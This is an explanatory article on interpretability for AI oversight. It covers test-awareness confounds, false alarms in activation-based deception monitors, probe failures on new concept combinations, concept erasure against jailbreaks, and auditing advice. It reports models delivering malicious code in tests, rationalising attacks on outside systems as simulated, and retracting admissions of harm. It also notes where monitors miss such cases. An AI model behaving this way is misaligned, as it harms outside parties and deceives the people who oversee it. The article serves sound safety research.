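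A second concept, that of being tested, complicates the comparison with newer models. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer Anthropic models were also more likely to recognise the scenarios as tests of alignment, so the researchers can't tell whether the models improved or only behaved better because they noticed the test.

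A two-by-two test could help, in which researchers weaken the model's concept of "harm", its concept of "this is a test", both, or neither. If attacks return when researchers weaken only "this is a test", the model's good behaviour depends on recognising tests. If either concept is enough to prevent an attack, attacks will return only when both are weak, so testing each concept separately would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

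### Alarms that confuse mention with action

Monitoring has a similar problem. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that reads activations doesn't have to rely on the model's account. But a "deception" feature can be active not only when a model deceives someone, but also when it summarises a novel about a con artist or warns a user about a scam.

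In an invented example, a company monitors 10,000 transcripts. "Deception" is active in 500 of them, and the model itself deceives someone in 10 of those 500. The company compares an alarm for "deception" with a detector for "the model itself deceives":

| Alarm | Total alarms | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deception" | 500 | 10 | 490 | 2% |
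| "The model itself deceives" | 50 | 9 | 41 | 18% |

The second detector misses one real case but leaves people with a tenth as many transcripts to check. It wrongly flags only 0.4% of the 9,990 honest transcripts, but most of its alarms are still false because deception is so rare in this example. A deception probe that caught the same 9 cases with a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 100 false alarms, and only 8% of its alarms would be right. For half of them to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. Accuracy on equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples is therefore a poor guide to how useful a probe would be in practice.

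A deception detector has to identify who is deceiving whom, which is a binding problem. A list of active concepts may not contain that information, as Dawlah and colleagues found with lists of active words. For example, "deception" and "the model" may both be active when a user asks the model to explain a scam, so raising an alarm whenever both are active would not be enough.

If the activation vector contains both the act and the actor, a monitor can combine them even if the model itself never forms a combined feature. Successful decoding on realistic data is therefore enough for monitoring, but editing also requires evidence that the model uses what the editor changes.

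### What recent detectors of hidden reasoning find

Anthropic's 2026 study also shows that alarms for something close to deception are hard to interpret. Anthropic searched the descriptions of activations for signs that Mythos 5 was rationalising (constructing an excuse to continue). A sign counted only if it appeared in at least 10 tokens of an answer in at least three of five repeated descriptions. Of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, 103 (4%) met this standard.

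Anthropic applied the same standard to an internal research model that had attacked outside systems in a separate incident. In 210 answers, the model wrote that it wouldn't attack real targets but continued anyway, usually arguing that the targets were simulated. The detector found a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of these. It found none in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This suggests that false alarms were rare in the comparison group, but nobody knows how many of the 210 answers were rationalisations, so the share it caught is also unknown.

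The descriptions could also be accurate without revealing anything hidden. One described the model as "building a justification for continuing", which was what the model was writing. Anthropic itself points out this innocent reading. The detector may not distinguish writing an argument from knowing that the argument is an excuse, much as an alarm for "deception" does not distinguish writing about deception from deceiving.

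Another tool scored how closely each activation resembled the average activation before a given word. Scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. This difference may be informative when averaged over a long transcript, but it is too small to identify which individual statements were made with hidden doubt.

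### Probes and unfamiliar combinations

Monitors will be used on combinations of concepts that were missing from their training examples, which is where Marks's worry about exclusive-or features applies. For example, a deception probe trained only on nonfiction may partly rely on a feature for "exactly one of deception and fiction". That feature tracks deception in nonfiction, but in fiction it tracks the absence of deception.

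The size of the effect depends on how strongly the model represents each feature. Let the exclusive-or have strength 1 and "deception" strength s, both positive for deceptive nonfiction, and suppose the probe weights each feature by its strength:

reading for deceptive nonfiction = s² + 1

reading for deceptive fiction = s² − 1

Honest text gives the same readings with a minus sign.

| Strength of "deception" (s) | Deceptive nonfiction | Deceptive fiction |
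|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 |

If the two features are equally strong, the probe can't separate deceptive fiction from honest fiction. If "deception" is twice as strong, the probe still classifies every example correctly, but with a smaller margin. Another researcher made this point in reply to Marks, arguing that basic features vary more strongly than incidental combinations of them, as they did in Marks's measurements.

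The reply works less well when many things change at once. Suppose "deception" has strength 2 and the training data hold four unrelated features constant. The exclusive-or of each feature with "deception" has strength 1. The reading for deceptive text is 2² + 4 × 1² = 8. It falls by 2 for each feature that changes, reaching zero when all four have changed. This would match the common observation that probes get gradually worse as new data differ more from their training data.

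The two researchers also disagreed about whether this is a new kind of failure. In an earlier experiment, agents trained in a simple game where monsters were almost always present learned to collect shields, and kept collecting them when there were no monsters. Marks attributed this to an ordinary correlation between shields and high scores, and argued that exclusive-or features could cause failures even when no basic features were correlated. The other researcher replied that the exclusive-or is correlated with the target during training, so the two problems are the same. Under either view, a deception probe needs training examples from both fiction and nonfiction.

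Marks also found that, although a truth probe carried over from the "Alice" statements to the "Bob" ones, probes transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones. Combining truth with "not" is useful to a model in a way that combining it with the speaker's name isn't. So a probe's success with one unfamiliar feature is weak evidence that it will work with another.

### When overlap hides a concept

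*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and sparse autoencoders both fail at compositional generalisation, which means handling familiar concepts in new combinations. Overlapping directions can cause such a failure even if the model computes no combined feature. In an invented example, "deception" has the direction (1, 0) and "fiction" has (−0.6, 0.8). Someone trains a deception probe on nonfiction, and it learns the direction (1, 0) with a threshold of 0.5:

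deceptive nonfiction: (1, 0) · (1, 0) = 1, so the alarm sounds

deceptive fiction: (0.4, 0.8) · (1, 0) = 0.4, so it does not

"Deception" is just as strong in the second case, but "fiction" lowers the reading below the threshold. A sparse autoencoder that measures "deception" along the same direction with the same threshold would also miss it.

Sparse coding, the alternative in the paper's title, uses the same kind of search as compressed sensing. Here, the only strengths that reproduce (0.4, 0.8) are 1 for "deception" and 1 for "fiction", so the search would find both. But it needs a dictionary that includes "fiction", and it fails for some sets of directions, such as the pentagon. It also takes more computation than a single weighted sum, which matters for a monitor that checks every token.

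### Removing a harmful concept

Editing is harder than monitoring, because an edit must prevent the harmful behaviour without damaging anything else. The simplest edit removes the part of the activation vector that lies along the concept's direction.

In *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) judge an edit's faithfulness by whether the model resists both familiar harmful prompts and new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). They argue that erasing harmful concepts without making the model less useful is feasible in linear settings but not in the general nonlinear setting.

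An invented example shows one reason why combinations make editing hard. Suppose that an activation vector stores "poison" and "give to a person" along two perpendicular directions, and that a request is harmful only when both are present. Someone removes the direction halfway between them, (1, 1)/√2:

| Request | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither concept | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
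| Storing poison safely | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Giving someone a book | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Giving someone poison | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The edit removes the harmful request but also distorts both harmless ones. Removing any other direction in this plane would still distort at least one of them, because only a direction at right angles to both (1, 0) and (0, 1) leaves both unchanged. If an earlier layer had combined the concepts and stored the result along a third direction, perpendicular to both, the editor could remove that direction and leave "poison" and "give to a person" intact. This would prevent the harm only if later layers relied on the stored combination and didn't recompute it from the two concepts.

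The example is simpler than the paper's setting, but it illustrates what Yang and colleagues call entanglement between harmful and benign concepts. It also helps explain why the choice of layer matters. An edit before the model combines the concepts damages its responses to harmless requests, while an edit after it has chosen an answer may come too late. The infeasibility result covers nonlinear networks in general, so it doesn't rule out a clean edit of a particular concept in a particular model.

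Yang and colleagues propose changing the training data instead of looking for a better direction. Each training example includes written reasoning that first identifies any unsafe concept in the request and then determines the response. They report that this simplifies the boundary between harmful and benign activations and helps linear methods erase harmful concepts more effectively. The edited models were less vulnerable to familiar and new jailbreaks and still performed well on mathematics and programming.

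This could help if the model fails to combine the concept of harm with a request, but it might not if the model combines them and overrides the result. In the PyPI incident, for example, Anthropic confronted Mythos 5 in cases where the model had admitted some chance of real-world harm. The model stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7% of these cases, and in 56% it took back the admission.

### Giving a concept a fixed place

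Another approach is to choose a concept's direction before training, so nobody has to find it afterwards. One group tested this in a small network that compresses colours into four or five numbers and reconstructs them. "Red" stood in for a dangerous concept such as deception. During training, an extra term in the loss pulled examples labelled as red towards a chosen direction. This took about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064, and some of the labels were deliberately wrong.

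When the researchers removed that direction from the activations, the reconstruction error for red rose from 0 to about 0.28, close to the value of about 0.25 they had calculated for red turning into middle grey. The reconstruction of orange became somewhat worse, while lime and purple did not change. The damage to each colour grew with the square of its cosine similarity to red, so the researchers could predict the side effects from those similarities.

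Removing red permanently was harder. Setting the weights for the red dimension to zero also damaged cyan, because nothing had stopped the network from using that dimension for other colours. The researchers trained another version in which an additional term first pushed all colours away from the dimension and only later let red occupy it. Deleting the weights then removed red without measurably affecting the other colours.

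These results come from a very small network with no attention. In a transformer, the same concept could return from another token position or bypass the edited layer through the residual stream. Deception is also harder to label than red, and a developer might want to remove the model's tendency to deceive without removing its ability to recognise deception by others. Anchoring "deception" as a single concept would put both in the same place. To avoid this, the labels would have to separate "the model deceives" from "someone else deceives", and training would have to favour storing them along different directions.

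### Overlaps that several models share

Unexpected overlaps can also make an edit affect something unrelated. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, ICLR 2026) studied pairs of sparse autoencoder features that have unrelated meanings but interfere strongly. In one example, the researchers gave a language model an unfinished sentence about a brother trying a new recipe, then steered the model along the "Beethoven" direction to see how the next word changed.

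Gong and colleagues found that such overlaps are not random and that they transfer between models with different architectures and training methods. Models usually failed to recognise the association when shown the two concepts, so asking a model which concepts might interfere is unlikely to reveal these pairs. The researchers also report that people could exploit the overlaps to manipulate a model covertly, through steering or text in the prompt.

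Shared overlaps would make auditing easier, since auditors could search an open model for troublesome pairs and then test those pairs in a model with restricted access. Experiments by Lu and colleagues also suggest this could work, because a model's own interference scores had only a weak advantage over those from other models. But shared overlaps also make it riskier to use one model to monitor another. If "fiction" hides "deception" in both models, the second may miss the same cases as the first.

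### What an auditor should test

An auditor should test pairs of concepts as well as single ones. For 100 concepts, this takes 5,051 conditions: one with no concepts, 100 with a single concept and 4,950 with a pair. An automated test could cover all of them on a modest number of prompts. The same concepts form 161,700 three-way combinations, so an auditor would have to choose which of those to test.

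The most important combinations to test are those the safety claim depends on. If a developer says that a monitor detects deception by the model, the auditor should vary who deceives and whether the text is fictional. For an edit that removes help with poisoning, the tests should include poison without a victim and gifts without poison. Interference scores and overlaps found in other models can suggest less obvious pairs to test. These tests are still needed when additivity residuals are low, like those Ma and colleagues found when removing features, because a rare combination can matter a great deal for safety while contributing little to the average error.

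An auditor can test a monitor on new combinations of concepts by leaving one combination out of the monitor's training data. For example, the auditor could train the monitor on deceptive nonfiction, honest nonfiction and honest fiction, then test it on deceptive fiction. A monitor that fails this test may still have learned each concept well enough to pass separate tests for deception and fiction.

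The auditor should also report the false-alarm rate for each combination, because an average can hide a high rate for one of them. If 1% of honest transcripts are fiction and a monitor flags 10% of those but none of the others, its overall false-alarm rate is 0.1%. A publisher that used the model mainly for fiction would see a rate close to 10%. Confirming that a rate is low takes a large sample for each combination. If a monitor raised no false alarms on 3,000 independent honest transcripts of one combination, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1%, but would need another 3,000 to say the same about the next combination.
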